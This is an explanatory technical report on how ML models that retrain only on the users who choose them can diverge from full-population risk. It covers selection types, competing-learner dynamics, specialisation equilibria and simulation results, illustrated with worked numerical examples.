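# Full-population risk and observed loss when a model trains only on the users who choose it

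## Two kinds of loss and the ways users select a model

Many machine-learning models learn from the people who use them. A streaming service fits its recommendations to what its subscribers watch, and a speech recogniser improves by training on recordings of its users. Such a model can do well on its users and badly on everyone else, because its users are seldom a representative sample of the people it might serve. Econometricians call the general problem sample selection bias and encountered it mostly in surveys, where people choose whether to answer. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) restated the problem for machine learning, and later researchers studied it in markets where several services compete for the same users and each learns only from the users it attracts.

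In this report, a learner is a service or firm that trains a model on data from its own users. The learner records some features of each user, x, such as age, location, past purchases or an audio clip, and the model uses them to predict a label, y. The label is the true answer, such as the rating the user would give a film or the words a speaker actually said. A loss function, ℓ, measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

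A model's full-population risk is its average loss over everyone it might serve, whether or not they use it. Its observed loss is its average loss over the users who chose it. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let S equal 1 for a person who chose the model and 0 for a person who stayed away. Then

R(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ)]

L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ) | S = 1]

where E means the average over the population and the bar restricts that average to the model's users. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, use both quantities to study competing learners, with one difference in bookkeeping. They describe a learner's users by a distribution whose total mass is the learner's share of the population, not 1. A loss summed over that distribution shrinks whenever users leave, even if the model gets no better for anyone, so L here always includes the division by the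 share.

### The gap between the two losses

Write w for the observed share, the fraction of the population whose data the learner sees, and U for the average loss the model would have on absent users. Everybody is either observed or absent, so

R = wL + (1 − w)U

and subtracting L from both sides leaves

R − L = (1 − w) × (U − L).

The left side is the gap. On the right, 1 − w is the share of the population missing from the data, and U − L is how much worse the model does on the missing people than on its users. Because the two multiply, the gap can be small even when the learner has few users, provided the missing people resemble them, and it is small when nearly everyone is a user, almost regardless of how the rest differ.

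Survey statisticians have long used the same identity with the sign reversed. Groves and Couper illustrate it in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* with quarterly spending on clothes. Respondents report $201 on average. If 5% of people fail to respond and they spend $228 on average, the respondents' average is too low by $1.35; if they spend $501, it is too low by $15. If 40% fail to respond, the two errors grow to $10.80 and $120. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, points out that a survey organisation knows how many people failed to answer but not what they would have said. Similarly, a learner can measure L and can often work out w from the size of the market, but it has no labels from the people U covers.

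### A running example

Take a population that is 40% type A and 60% type B. Type A users choose the model with probability 0.9 and type B users with probability 0.1. The model errs on 4% of type A and 30% of type B, and within each type the error rate is the same for those who chose it and those who did not. For 10,000 people the counts are:

| | Type A | Type B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
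| Chose the model | 3,600 | 600 | 4,200 |
| Errors on those who chose it | 144 | 180 | 324 |
| Stayed away | 400 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| Errors it would make on those who stayed away | 16 | 1,620 | 1,636 |

The observed share is 42%, and the observed error is 324 out of 4,200, or 7.7%. The error would be 1,636 out of 5,800, or 28.2%, among absent users, and it is 1,960 out of 10,000, or 19.6%, over the whole population. The gap between the population error and the observed error is 11.9 percentage points, which matches the identity's result of 0.58 × (28.2 − 7.7) = 11.9. The observed error is lower than the population error only because type B makes up 60% of the population but 14% of the learner's users.

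More users of the same mix would not help. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error of any sample average splits exactly into three parts, an identity that *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out. Applied to losses it reads

L − R = ρ × √((1 − w)/w) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across the population and ρ is the correlation between choosing the model and suffering a loss from it. In the example ρ is about −0.25. Meng's work also gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate, roughly w/(1 − w) divided by ρ². Here that comes to 11 people. Eleven people drawn at random would locate the full-population error about as well as all 4,200 users do, and a learner with 4.2 million users in the same proportions would be no better off.

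Much weaker correlations also make estimates less accurate when the observed share is small. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes a sample of 2.3 million potential US voters, about 1% of those eligible, that estimated Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than about 400 randomly chosen voters who answered truthfully would have. By the same formula, a correlation of about 0.005 is enough to cause this loss of accuracy.

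The gap can also be negative. If we swap the two choice probabilities, so that type B tends to choose the model and type A tends to avoid it, the observed error becomes 28.2%, while the population error is still 19.6%. A tool that people use only for hard cases would show the same pattern. The simulations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) include both directions. In one, a case is most likely to have a recorded label when it lies close to the model's decision boundary, where prediction is difficult. In another, a case is most likely to have a label when it lies far from the boundary.

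### Random selection, selection on features, selection on outcomes

How much a learner can do about the gap depends on what drives users' choice. Under random selection, S is independent of x and y, so the observed users are representative of the population and the gap is zero apart from sampling noise.

People almost never choose a product at random, so everyday examples of random selection come from deliberate assignment. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn decides which members to survey about its service. A hashing function converts each member's ID number into a value between 0 and 100, the system divides that range into buckets, and each day one bucket gets the survey. The hashed value carries no information about the member's opinions. Drawing at random from the eligible members would have gradually skewed the remaining pool towards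 light users, because heavy users come up for survey more often and each survey puts them into a rest period. The buckets determine only who receives the survey, and members still choose whether to answer it.

Selection on features means that the only relevant influences on a user's choice are the features the learner records, so users with the same features are alike whether or not they choose the model. Formally, P(S = 1 | x, y) = P(S = 1 | x). Age is a likely example. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults said in February that they use ChatGPT, including 61% of those aged 18 to 29 and 19% of those 65 and over. If a learner records age, and if the 70-year-olds who use its model are like those who do not, this is selection on features. The second condition is a strong assumption, and usage figures by age cannot show whether it holds.

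Selection on outcomes occurs when that condition fails, so that choice still depends on the label, or on the loss the user would suffer, after accounting for the features. For example, one participant in *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a speaker with an African accent, gave up on a voice assistant after it repeatedly failed to understand. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Overall, 49.8% listed stopping use as one way they cope when speech recognition fails them, ranging from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. These figures don't estimate how many dialect speakers leave for good, because the participants were volunteers who all reported using voice technology regularly. Some of the stopping was presumably temporary, and people who had quit altogether had little chance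 of being in the study.

Whether selection is on features or on outcomes depends on which features the learner records. In the running example, a learner that records type faces selection on features, because within each type, users are equally likely to choose the model whether it gets them right or wrong. If the learner doesn't record type, the same choices become selection on outcomes, because 48% of all the people the model gets right choose it, compared with 17% of those it gets wrong. For this reason, Zadrozny recommends that a model predicting the side effects of a treatment take as input everything doctors use to decide who gets the treatment, even variables with no direct bearing on side effects.

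Statisticians who work on missing data call the three situations missing completely at random, missing at random, and not missing at random. The second term is misleading because it corresponds to selection on features, which is not random.

### Covariate shift and overlap

Covariate shift is a condition on the data. It means that the features are distributed differently among observed users and in the population, while the label given the features is distributed the same in both. Bayes' rule shows which kinds of selection allow it:

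P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x).

The final ratio equals 1 for every label exactly when choice does not depend on y once x is known. Selection based only on features meets this condition, and it produces covariate shift whenever the chance of choosing varies with x. Random selection also meets the condition and leaves the distribution of features unchanged, so it produces no shift. Selection that depends on the label given the features violates the condition.

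A variant of the example shows what happens when this condition fails. Suppose the learner records type, and type B users still choose the model 10% of the time overall, but those it would get wrong choose it 3% of the time and those it would get right choose it 13% of the time. The error among observed type B users is then 9%, while the error among all type B users is still 30%. Knowing the true number of type B people in the population no longer corrects the estimate, because the type B users in the data are disproportionately those the model gets right.

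Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine how selection affects the best predictor obtainable from the observed data. When selection depends only on features or on a recorded subgroup, and the model uses both, that predictor is also correct for the full population. When selection depends on the label, its probabilities are wrong for the full population. Even a model that gives the best possible prediction for every type of user can have a higher full-population risk than observed loss, because the labels of the users who stay away can be harder to predict.

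Overlap is a separate requirement that every kind of user in the population have some chance of being observed, or P(S = 1 | x) > 0 for every x that occurs. The example has overlap because one in ten type B users shows up. If none did, the observed error would be 4% and the data would contain nothing about the majority of the population, so no importance weight could make up for the missing users. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) make the slightly stronger assumption that this chance stays above some fixed positive number. They also note that data can partly test overlap but cannot directly test whether selection depends only on features.

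### When the model decides who is in the sample

When users choose whether to use a model, the model partly determines who is in the sample, so S depends on θ. Changing the model changes both each person's loss and the set of people over whom the learner averages. In an ordinary biased sample, the cause of the bias lies outside the thing being evaluated. In the clothing survey, for example, nobody stays away because the estimate of average spending is poor.

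Researchers have modeled this dependence in several ways. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) let users stay or quit according to their group's expected loss. Under one of their example rules, the share who stay is one minus the error rate, so 96% of current type A users and 70% of current type B users would stay for another round. This choice is quality-driven, but it would also be selection on features if the learner recorded the group, which it does not do in the paper.

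In other models, each user responds to their own loss. Narang and colleagues have a user follow a fixed preference for one service with probability τ, the habit weight, and otherwise pick the service with the lowest loss for that user. Because this loss depends on the label, the second kind of choice is selection on outcomes. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) argue in *Competing AI* that users can choose this way without knowing the label if they have some side information about which predictor is likely to be right. Their model includes a parameter, α, for how good that information is.

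These rules differ in whether they preserve overlap, meaning that every user has some chance of choosing every service. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) assumes that a user picks uniformly at random among k services with probability ζ and otherwise takes the one with the lowest loss, so every user has at least a ζ/k chance of choosing any given service. In the model of Ginart and colleagues, the chance is also never zero, but it can be tiny. With two predictors, one right and one wrong, the user chooses the wrong one 12% of the time at α = 2 and 0.03% of the time at α = 8. Under the rule with a habit weight, a service gets no data from users whose fixed preference and lowest loss are both for other services. Retraining a model only on the users who chose it carries this selection into the next model.

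Even before any retraining, the dependence can make observed loss rise while full-population loss falls. Suppose the learner in the running example cuts its error on type B from 30% to 20%, and type B users respond by choosing it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. Full-population error falls from 19.6% to 13.6%, but observed error rises from 7.7% to 10.4% because type B users, who still have a higher error rate than type A users, now make up a larger share of the learner's users.

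## How training on one's own users opens the gap

When a learner retrains on the users it has, the new model suits some people better and others worse, and the next users choose among the changed models. The gap can grow this way even if nobody's tastes change and every learner trains correctly on its own data.

### One user at a time

Su and Dean treat the loop as a stream of single users. Their algorithm, multi-learner streaming gradient descent, repeats three steps:

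1. One user arrives at random from the whole population.
2. The user picks a service.
3. The chosen learner sees the user's features and label and adjusts its model slightly to lower its loss on that user. Every other learner keeps its model unchanged.

If the user picks learner i, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η ∇ℓ(x, y; θᵢ)

where ∇ℓ, the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a step size that shrinks over time. The learners do not coordinate, and a learner knows nothing about the people who went elsewhere.

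For the second step, Narang and colleagues use the rule with a habit weight τ, the chance that a user goes to a fixed favourite, for instance out of brand loyalty or familiarity, instead of choosing by loss. A learner's data therefore come from people whose favourite it is and from people it currently predicts better than its rivals do. The first group never changes, but the second depends on every learner's model, so a learner can lose users because a rival improved.

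A market with two services shows what one update does. Each service's model predicts y = θx, where the slope θ is its only parameter, and the loss is the squared error. Group 1 is 10% of the population and has y = 9x, while group 2 is the other 90% and has y = −x. In both groups, x has mean zero and variance one, and the services record nothing that reveals a user's group. Everyone in group 1 prefers service 1, and everyone in group 2 prefers service 2.

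Suppose learner 1 starts with a slope of 0.5 and learner 2 with −0.5, and a group 1 user with x = 1 arrives. The user's label is 9, so the loss would be 72.25 at service 1 and 90.25 at service 2. The user chooses service 1, which both habit and loss favor. With a step size of 0.1, learner 1's slope moves from 0.5 to 2.2, and its loss on this user drops to 46.24. But for a group 2 user with the same x, whose label is −1, learner 1's loss rises from 2.25 to 10.24. Learner 1's full-population risk rises from 9.25 to 13.84. Its own data don't show this increase, because group 2 users were already going to service 2 and now have even more reason to.

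### The loss that all the learners lower together

It isn't obvious that this process ever settles. Each learner follows its own users, and each update can send users to a rival, whose next update can send them back. Su and Dean proved that it does settle, using the quantity

f = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

where wᵢ is learner i's observed share and Lᵢ its observed loss. Everyone picks exactly one service, so the shares add up to 1 and f is the average loss that users actually experience. With step sizes proportional to 1/t at step t, and under some regularity conditions, the models converge with probability one to stationary points of f. These are points where a tiny change to any model's parameters leaves f unchanged to first order. Theorem 1 of Narang and colleagues gives the same result for users with fixed favourites.

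Suppose learner 1 changes its parameters by a tiny amount γ. This affects f in two ways: learner 1's existing users now have a different loss, and some users switch services. The proof depends on the second effect being negligible. Users switch only if two services were almost equally good for them, so switching changes each one's loss by at most order γ. The fraction of users who switch also shrinks to zero as γ does, so their total effect is negligible next to γ. People who follow habit don't switch at all. That leaves only the effect on existing users, which equals learner 1's share times the average gradient over those users.

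Learner 1's average update points exactly against this quantity, because an arriving user picks learner 1 with probability w₁, and learner 1 then steps against that user's gradient. So all the learners reduce the same function, f, on average, although none of them can compute it. Game theorists call a shared function like this a potential. The average update lowers f wherever its slope isn't zero, which rules out endless cycling. The noise from single users dies out because the step sizes shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. The step sizes still add up to infinity, so they don't limit how far the models can move.

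This cancellation depends on the choice rule. Ginart and colleagues use a smoother rule, in which the chance of picking a service falls exponentially with its loss, so people can switch even when they are far from indifferent. Su and Dean point out that under such a rule the gradient of f for one model depends on the other services' losses, which a learner can't observe. Training in batches doesn't move the stationary points. If a learner averages the gradient over the users in a batch who chose it, its expected step has the same direction and is larger by a factor of one over its share.

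For the losses in these papers, each learner at a stationary point has the best model for its current users, so it can't reduce its observed loss by training further on the same mix of users. Convergence to such a point gives no information about full-population risk, because f includes each learner's errors only on the people who use its service.

In the two-group market, f is lower for the outcome with the higher full-population risk. If both learners had a slope of 0, users would experience an average loss of 9, and each model would have a full-population risk of 9. If learner 1 had a slope of 9 and learner 2 a slope of −1, every user could find a perfect model and f would be 0, but learner 1's full-population risk would be 90. Su and Dean chose f as their objective on the grounds that an average over the whole population does not account for people's tendency to choose the service that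 works for them. They also warn that specialised models lose accuracy over the whole population.

### Two specialists

Because x has variance one, a model with slope θ has an average loss of (9 − θ)² on group 1 and (−1 − θ)² on group 2. Over the whole population this gives

R(θ) = 0.1(9 − θ)² + 0.9(−1 − θ)² = 9 + θ².

The best single slope is 0, with a risk of 9. At that slope, the average loss is 81 for the small group and 1 for the large one.

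A learner that trains only on group 1 ends with a slope of 9, an observed loss of zero and a full-population risk of 9 + 81 = 90. A learner that trains only on group 2 ends with a slope of −1, an observed loss of zero and a full-population risk of 10. The identity from the previous section gives the same gap for the first learner. Its data is missing 90% of the population, and its average loss on those people is 100, so the gap is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

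The two risks differ so much because the groups differ in size. Let q be a group's share of the population and D the difference between the two groups' slopes, which is 10 here. The lowest possible risk is q(1 − q)D², and a learner that specialises in that group has risk (1 − q)D², which is the lowest possible risk divided by q. For learner 1 that is 9/0.1 = 90, and for learner 2 it is 9/0.9 = 10. A learner specialising in half the population would have only twice the lowest possible risk.

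Theorem 2 of Narang and colleagues shows that for any positive ε, any larger Γ, and any habit weight of at least one half, there is a market in which some model has a full-population risk of at most ε, but streaming training always leads to a single outcome where some learner's risk is at least Γ. The proof builds a market with two groups and sets the share of the smaller one, the learner's niche, to ε/(Γ + ε). The market described here is the case ε = 10 and Γ = 90. A learner can therefore do arbitrarily badly compared with the best model, but in this construction a larger gap relative to ε requires a smaller niche. Making Γ a thousand times ε requires a niche of about 0.1% of users.

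The rule about shares assumes that x varies equally in both groups. If it doesn't, the relevant share is the group's share of the total of x² across the population. Suppose the two groups are equally large, but the variance of x is 0.01 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. A specialist in group 1 then has 101 times the optimal risk, even though half the population uses it. Its users' features vary so little that they contribute almost nothing to the best overall fit.

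### Why strong habit leaves only the specialists

By the theorem, the market also has no other stationary points. A user whose true slope is β suffers a loss of (β − θ)²x² from a model with slope θ, so whatever the user's x, the better service is the one whose slope is closer to β. All the users in a group who choose by loss therefore make the same choice, which leaves only four possible arrangements of these users. An arrangement can give a stationary point only if these users still prefer the service they are using once each service has the best slope for the users it gets.

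- If both groups choose service 1, learner 2 keeps only the group 2 users who come by habit. Its best slope is −1, which is perfect for group 2, so the group 2 users who choose by loss would leave service 1.
- If both groups choose service 2, learner 1 keeps only habitual group 1 users and fits them perfectly with a slope of 9. The group 1 users who choose by loss would then go to service 1.
- If each group chooses the other group's favourite, both learners get a mixture of users. Whether this arrangement lasts depends on τ.
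- If each group chooses its own favourite, the slopes are 9 and −1, and nobody has a reason to move.

In the mixed arrangement at τ = 0.7, service 1 gets 70% of group 1 by habit, which is 7% of the population, and 30% of group 2 by loss, which is 27% of the population, so group 1 makes up 20.6% of service 1's users. Service 2 gets the rest of each group, 3% and 63% of the population, so group 1 makes up 4.5% of its users. A learner's best slope is −1 + 10m, where m is the proportion of its users who come from group 1. This slope is 1.06 for learner 1 and −0.55 for learner 2. Learner 2 is now closer to −1, so the group 2 users who were choosing service 1 by loss switch to service 2, and the group 1 users who were choosing service 2 switch to service 1. This returns the market to the arrangement that leads to the specialists.

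The same happens for every τ above one half. In the mixed arrangement, service 1 gets a fraction τ of group 1 and 1 − τ of group 2, and service 2 gets the reverse. Group 1 is therefore more strongly represented at service 1, so learner 1's slope rises above learner 2's and both groups return to the services they prefer. Theorem 1 guarantees that the models approach some stationary point, and the only one left is the one with specialist models.

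The specialists are stable even without strong habit. Slopes of 9 and −1 are an equilibrium for every value of τ, including zero, because each service is the perfect choice for one group. A habit weight above one half removes the alternative.

### The swapped equilibrium under weaker habit

When τ is below one half, the mixed arrangement is also an equilibrium. At τ = 0.3 the numbers are the same as at τ = 0.7, with the learners swapped. Service 1 gets 3% of the population from group 1, by habit, and 63% from group 2, by loss. Service 2 gets the other 7% from group 1 and 27% from group 2. Learner 1's slope is then −0.55 and learner 2's is 1.06. This time the users who choose by loss have no reason to switch, because learner 1 is closer to group 2's slope of −1 and learner 2 is closer to group 1's slope of 9.

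| | Slope | Group 1 among its users | Observed loss | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, learner 1 | 9 | 100% | 0 | 90 |
| Specialists, learner 2 | −1 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Swapped at τ = 0.3, learner 1 | −0.55 | 4.5% | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Swapped at τ = 0.3, learner 2 | 1.06 | 20.6% | 16.3 | 10.1 |

Both risks in the swapped equilibrium are close to the optimum of 9. The reason is that a learner's risk depends on how far its mix of users is from the population's, which is 10% group 1. Substituting the slope −1 + 10m into the formula for R gives

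R = 9 + 100(m − 0.1)².

Habit brings each learner one group and choice by loss brings it the other, so neither learner's mix strays far from 10%.

Users' average loss is 8.4 in the swapped equilibrium and zero with the specialists, so the two outcomes rank in opposite order by f and by worst full-population risk. The table also shows a negative gap for learner 2, whose observed loss of 16.3 exceeds its full-population risk of 10.1 because the group it serves worst is overrepresented among its users.

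Which equilibrium the market reaches depends on where it starts. If both slopes begin between −1 and 9 and τ is below one half, the average updates never change which learner has the higher slope. The market moves toward the specialist equilibrium if learner 1 starts with the higher slope, and toward the swapped equilibrium if learner 2 does. Noise in the early updates, when steps are large, could still push a market from one path to the other. Narang (2026) says in *Feedback Loops in Interactive Machine Learning* that this dependence on the starting point is the obstacle to a general formula for the final risk when τ is below one half.

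Mixing protects the learners less as habit weakens further. At τ = 0.1, half of learner 2's users in the swapped equilibrium come from group 1, so learner 2 has a slope of 4 and a risk of 25. At τ = 0 nobody follows habit, so no mixing remains and the swapped equilibrium is the two specialists with their roles exchanged.

So habit can either keep a learner at a poor slope or help it reach a better one, depending on which users it brings. In this market every favourite matches the user's group exactly, which is the worst case. If favourites had nothing to do with group, habit would bring each learner a representative sample, and at τ = 1 both learners would reach the best slope of 0. Su and Dean's original rule, in which some users choose at random, has a similar effect. If 20% of users picked one of the two services at random, a tenth of group 2 would end up at service 1 by chance, even though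 they would be better off at service 2. Learner 1 would then settle at a slope of 4 instead of 9, and its risk would be 25 instead of 90, which removes most of the excess risk.

### Limits of the result

Theorem 2 proves that such markets exist, but not that they are common. Simulations are needed to estimate how large the gap becomes on realistic data. The theory also assumes convex losses and models that are linear in their features or in a fixed transformation of them. It does not cover deep networks, although Narang and colleagues see the same pattern in a simulation with small neural networks.

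A more flexible model would not help in the two-group market, because a person's group can't be predicted from the features. At any given x, 10% of people have the label 9x and 90% have −x, so the average label is zero and no function of x can have a risk below 9. Learner 1's users have the same distribution of x as everyone else, so there is no covariate shift and every importance weight equals 1. But their labels are unrepresentative, which makes this an extreme case of selection on outcomes.

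If each user's group were recorded, a model with a separate slope for each group could serve everyone perfectly. But the specialists still couldn't learn that model. Learner 1, for example, has no users from group 2, so overlap fails and it can't estimate the second slope.

The proof also has two technical gaps. The first is that the theorem includes τ = ½, but the step that rules out the mixed arrangement requires τ > ½. At τ = ½, each learner would get 5% of the population from group 1 and 45% from group 2. Both slopes would be 0, so every user would be indifferent between the services and the proof could not rely on a strict preference. This case needs its own argument, though the conclusion may well still hold, because f falls as soon as learner 1's slope rises slightly above 0, and random updates would probably start that process.

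The other gap is that the theorem assumes features and labels have a continuous joint density, with probability spread smoothly over the plane of x and y. In the market used to prove it, all the labels lie on two lines, which have no area. Adding a little noise to the labels would restore the density, but users in the same group would no longer all prefer the same service. For instance, the label of someone with x near zero would be mostly noise, so that person might prefer either service. The four arrangements would then no longer cover every possibility. With little noise the specialists should remain almost unchanged, but the proof that nothing else is stable would have to be redone.

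Finally, in the model, every user stays in the market and keeps the same favourite service. A person who gets bad predictions from that service is just as likely to return to it next time. If people instead learned from bad experiences, habit would weaken, and a learner would get fewer of the users it serves badly. With only one service, as in the work of Hashimoto and colleagues, those users could leave altogether.

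## Deciding which loss matters and how large the gap can be

In the two-group market, the outcome with the lowest loss for users also left one learner with ten times the lowest possible full-population risk. Whether this is a problem depends on which loss a learner should try to lower, and researchers who study this feedback loop disagree about that.

### Two targets

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, judge a market by the loss that users experience. In their model, each group of users divides its use among several services. Groups shift towards the services that predict them better, and each service retrains on its current users. The total risk is the average loss over all use, which is the quantity f from the previous section with groups in place of single users. They define social welfare so that it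 increases whenever total risk falls.

By that standard the feedback loop is beneficial, because total risk never rises if groups and services only make changes that lower their own average loss. The stable outcomes are almost always segmented, with each group using a single service. The one exception is when a group splits its use among services that are all the best possible for it, and a tiny change in the loss functions is enough to end that split.

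Su and Dean use the same target for individual users. On this view, full-population risk counts errors that nobody experiences. Learner 1's risk of 90 in the two-group market comes entirely from group 2, whose members all use learner 2 and get perfect predictions.

Narang and colleagues instead have each learner aim to lower its full-population risk. They worry that a specialised learner can't improve for the users it serves badly, because those users don't choose it and so it gets no data about them. They also worry that platforms will split the population into echo chambers instead of learning models that work for everyone.

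A formula in Su and Dean's paper connects the two targets. Under their choice rule, in which a user picks at random with probability ζ, the average loss is

f = (1 − ζ) × B + ζ × M

where B is the average loss if everyone took the best service for them, and M is the mean of the services' full-population risks. M appears because the people who pick at random are a representative sample of the population, so their average loss at any service is that service's full-population risk. The more often people choose without regard to fit, the more full-population risk counts towards what users experience.

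In the two-group market, the specialists with slopes of 9 and −1 have B = 0 and M = (90 + 10)/2 = 50. If 20% of users picked at random and the slopes stayed where they were, the average loss would be 10, slightly worse than the 9 that two services with a slope of 0 would give. Once both services have retrained to adapt to the random arrivals, the average loss falls to about 5.5. So specialisation still helps users on average in this market, although learner 1's full-population risk is 25.

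### When each target applies

In the running example, the learner has an observed error of 7.7% and a full-population error of 19.6%. Suppose the 5,800 people who stay away use a rival that errs on 20% of type A and 5% of type B. The rival makes 350 errors on them and the learner makes 324 on its own users, so people experience 674 errors out of 10,000, or 6.7%. The learner's full-population error is then a poor measure of what people experience. But if the rival closed and everyone moved to the learner, they would experience an error rate of exactly 19.6%.

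Full-population risk is the loss users would experience if everybody had to use this model. It matters most for a provider that is, or could become, the only one. With many services and well-informed users, the loss that users actually experience is the better target. Dean and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the single-learner setting of Hashimoto and colleagues, where a group that gets poor predictions can only stay or leave. When there are several services, another one may specialise in that group, so small groups can end up better off.

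Habit strengthens the case for full-population risk only if it leads people to use services that suit them badly. In the two-group market, everyone's favourite was also the best service for them, so habit left no one worse off. People who stay with whichever service they happened to try first are more like Su and Dean's random users.

A learner that plans to expand needs a model that works for the people it hopes to attract. Ginart and colleagues note that specialisation could be costly for a company that tries to expand its user base to the whole population. If the learner is targeting one group, the loss on that group is more informative than either average. In the running example, the learner would have a 30% error rate on new type B users, well above both averages (7.7% and 19.6%).

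A learner with a duty to serve groups that the market neglects must also look beyond its current users, but a low full-population risk doesn't show that it has met that duty. In the two-group market, the slope with the lowest full-population risk has a loss of 81 on the small group and 1 on the large one. Dean and colleagues note that minimizing total risk can also leave a small enough group with an arbitrarily high loss.

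The two targets conflict only when a learner can't improve for outsiders without getting worse for its users. In the two-group market, this conflict is unavoidable because the features don't reveal a person's group. In the running example, a learner that records type could lower its error on type B without changing its predictions for type A. Better features and more flexible models can remove some of the conflict, provided the learner can get the data.

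Even if experienced loss is the right target, competition may not bring it close to its minimum. Dean and colleagues show that finding the best assignment of groups to services is a form of k-means clustering, which is computationally hard in general. Services that react only to their current users can therefore settle on a worse assignment. One of their examples has three groups and two services. Each group has an ideal parameter value, and its loss is the squared distance from that value. The ideal values are 0, 1 and 5, and the groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. The best arrangement puts one service at 0.5 for the first two groups and the other at 5 for the third, with an average loss of 0.225. But if the first group has a service to itself and the other two share one, the services settle at 0 and about 1.73. No group then gains by switching, and the average loss is 1.31,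 nearly six times the minimum.

Adding services can help a market escape such an outcome. Dean and colleagues prove that if a service splits into two identical copies while its model is still not ideal for one of its groups, a small disturbance sends the market to a state with lower total risk. They also simulated a market that began with 50 groups and two services, and split a randomly chosen service in two each time the market settled. Total risk fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up with higher losses than before.

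### How much accuracy specialisation costs

Most estimates of the gap come from simulations. Researchers usually take a real dataset, treat each record as a user, and program a rule for how that user picks a service. Because the choices are simulated, the results show the gap a rule would produce but not how often people follow that rule.

Ginart and colleagues ran such simulations on three datasets, with the tasks of recognising hand postures, predicting whether an adult has a high income, and classifying pictures of clothing. Users followed the paper's softmax choice rule, which makes them e^α times as likely to pick a given correct predictor as a given wrong one. When α = 0, they choose at random.

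A second version of each simulation gave the winning predictor a random draw from the population instead of the user who had chosen it. The predictors still received the same amount of data, so any difference in accuracy came from selection. Raising α, which made users better informed, pushed each predictor's accuracy over the whole population further below this baseline. The loss of accuracy was largest with an intermediate number of predictors. With very many, each one received too little data for the feedback to have much effect.

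The predictors also specialised without anyone planning it. At high α, four small neural networks split five hand postures between them, with each handling one or two and doing poorly on the rest. Among eight networks that predicted income, one specialised in men and another in women.

Users in these simulations appear only once, and their choices depend directly on whether a prediction is correct. Ginart and colleagues also simulated users who returned repeatedly to competing recommenders and learned from past recommendations which one suited them. These users' preferences were also artificial. Recommendations for a randomly chosen user again got worse, so the effect does not require users to know in advance which service is right.

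The same paper proves three lower bounds on how much competition raises risk. Each compares the average risk of the competing predictors with the risk of a single predictor that gets all the data, as the number of users grows without limit.

- Theorem 4.1 assumes that users always find a correct predictor if there is one. For any amount of starting data, there is a population for which the ratio of the two risks is infinite. In that population the features determine the label, so a single predictor's error goes to zero. But a competitor that starts with unlucky data can keep losing the users it gets wrong, and it then never receives the data that would correct it.
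- Theorem 4.2 covers two nearest-neighbour predictors, which copy the label of the most similar past user, and allows users to make mistakes. The guaranteed increase in risk is tiny. It is at most about 0.6% with two starting samples per predictor and less than 0.001% with ten.
- Theorem 4.3 covers linear regression. If users always choose the predictor with the lowest loss, the worst-case ratio for k competitors is at least 2k/(k + 1), which is 1.33 for two competitors and approaches 2 for many. If users are only slightly better than random, the guaranteed increase is about 0.01% with one starting sample and shrinks as the number of samples grows.

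These bounds give the minimum increase in risk in unfavourable populations, so the actual increase can be large even when the bound is small. The two-group market satisfies the assumption about data in Theorem 4.3, and its two specialists have an average risk of 50, compared with an optimum of 9. The ratio is 5.6, far above the guaranteed minimum of 1.33.

The theorems don't settle how much a learner gains from starting with representative data, because they give only lower bounds. These bounds shrink quickly with more starting data for nearest neighbours and more slowly for regression. Ginart and colleagues infer that such data may be more useful for nearest neighbours, but a shrinking lower bound doesn't prove that the quantity it bounds also shrinks. In their simulations, each predictor started with only three samples for postures and income and 100 for clothing, just enough to do slightly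 better than guessing. An established firm with a large representative dataset would start from a much stronger position.

Su and Dean ran a simulation that measured each service's accuracy both on its own users and over the whole population. Two, four or six services used 2018 census records from Alabama to predict whether a person has a job, and users always picked the service with the lowest loss. For comparison, they also ran the simulation with sharing, where every service trained on every user. Without sharing, the services were more accurate on their own users, and this advantage grew with the number of services. However, they were less accurate over the whole population, and that accuracy fell as services were added. In some runs, it also kept falling as training went on.

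In simulations with three services, sharing data raised users' average loss when they mostly chose well, but lowered it when they often chose at random. Specialised services are of little use to people who don't choose the right one, and sharing gives every service more data to learn from.

Narang and colleagues used the same census task and film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. Five learners competed for 4,000 rounds, and 30% of choices followed a fixed favourite. To assign the favourites, they grouped users with similar features into five clusters and gave each cluster its own learner. They compared the learners with a model trained on everyone's data:

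| Setting | Learners described | Census accuracy | MovieLens squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner is a market leader | Worst learner | About 47%, against 79% for the model trained on everyone | Above 5.6, against 2.95 |
| Most learners have good models for everyone | The two specialised learners | 22 to 25 points below the model trained on everyone | 2.0 to 2.9 above it |

These are large gaps. An accuracy of 47% on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. MovieLens ratings run from half a star to five stars, so guessing 2.75 for every film would give a squared error of at most 5.06, and the worst learner's error was higher. The census test set had only about 380 people, but sampling error at that size is around five percentage points, far too little to explain a difference of 32.

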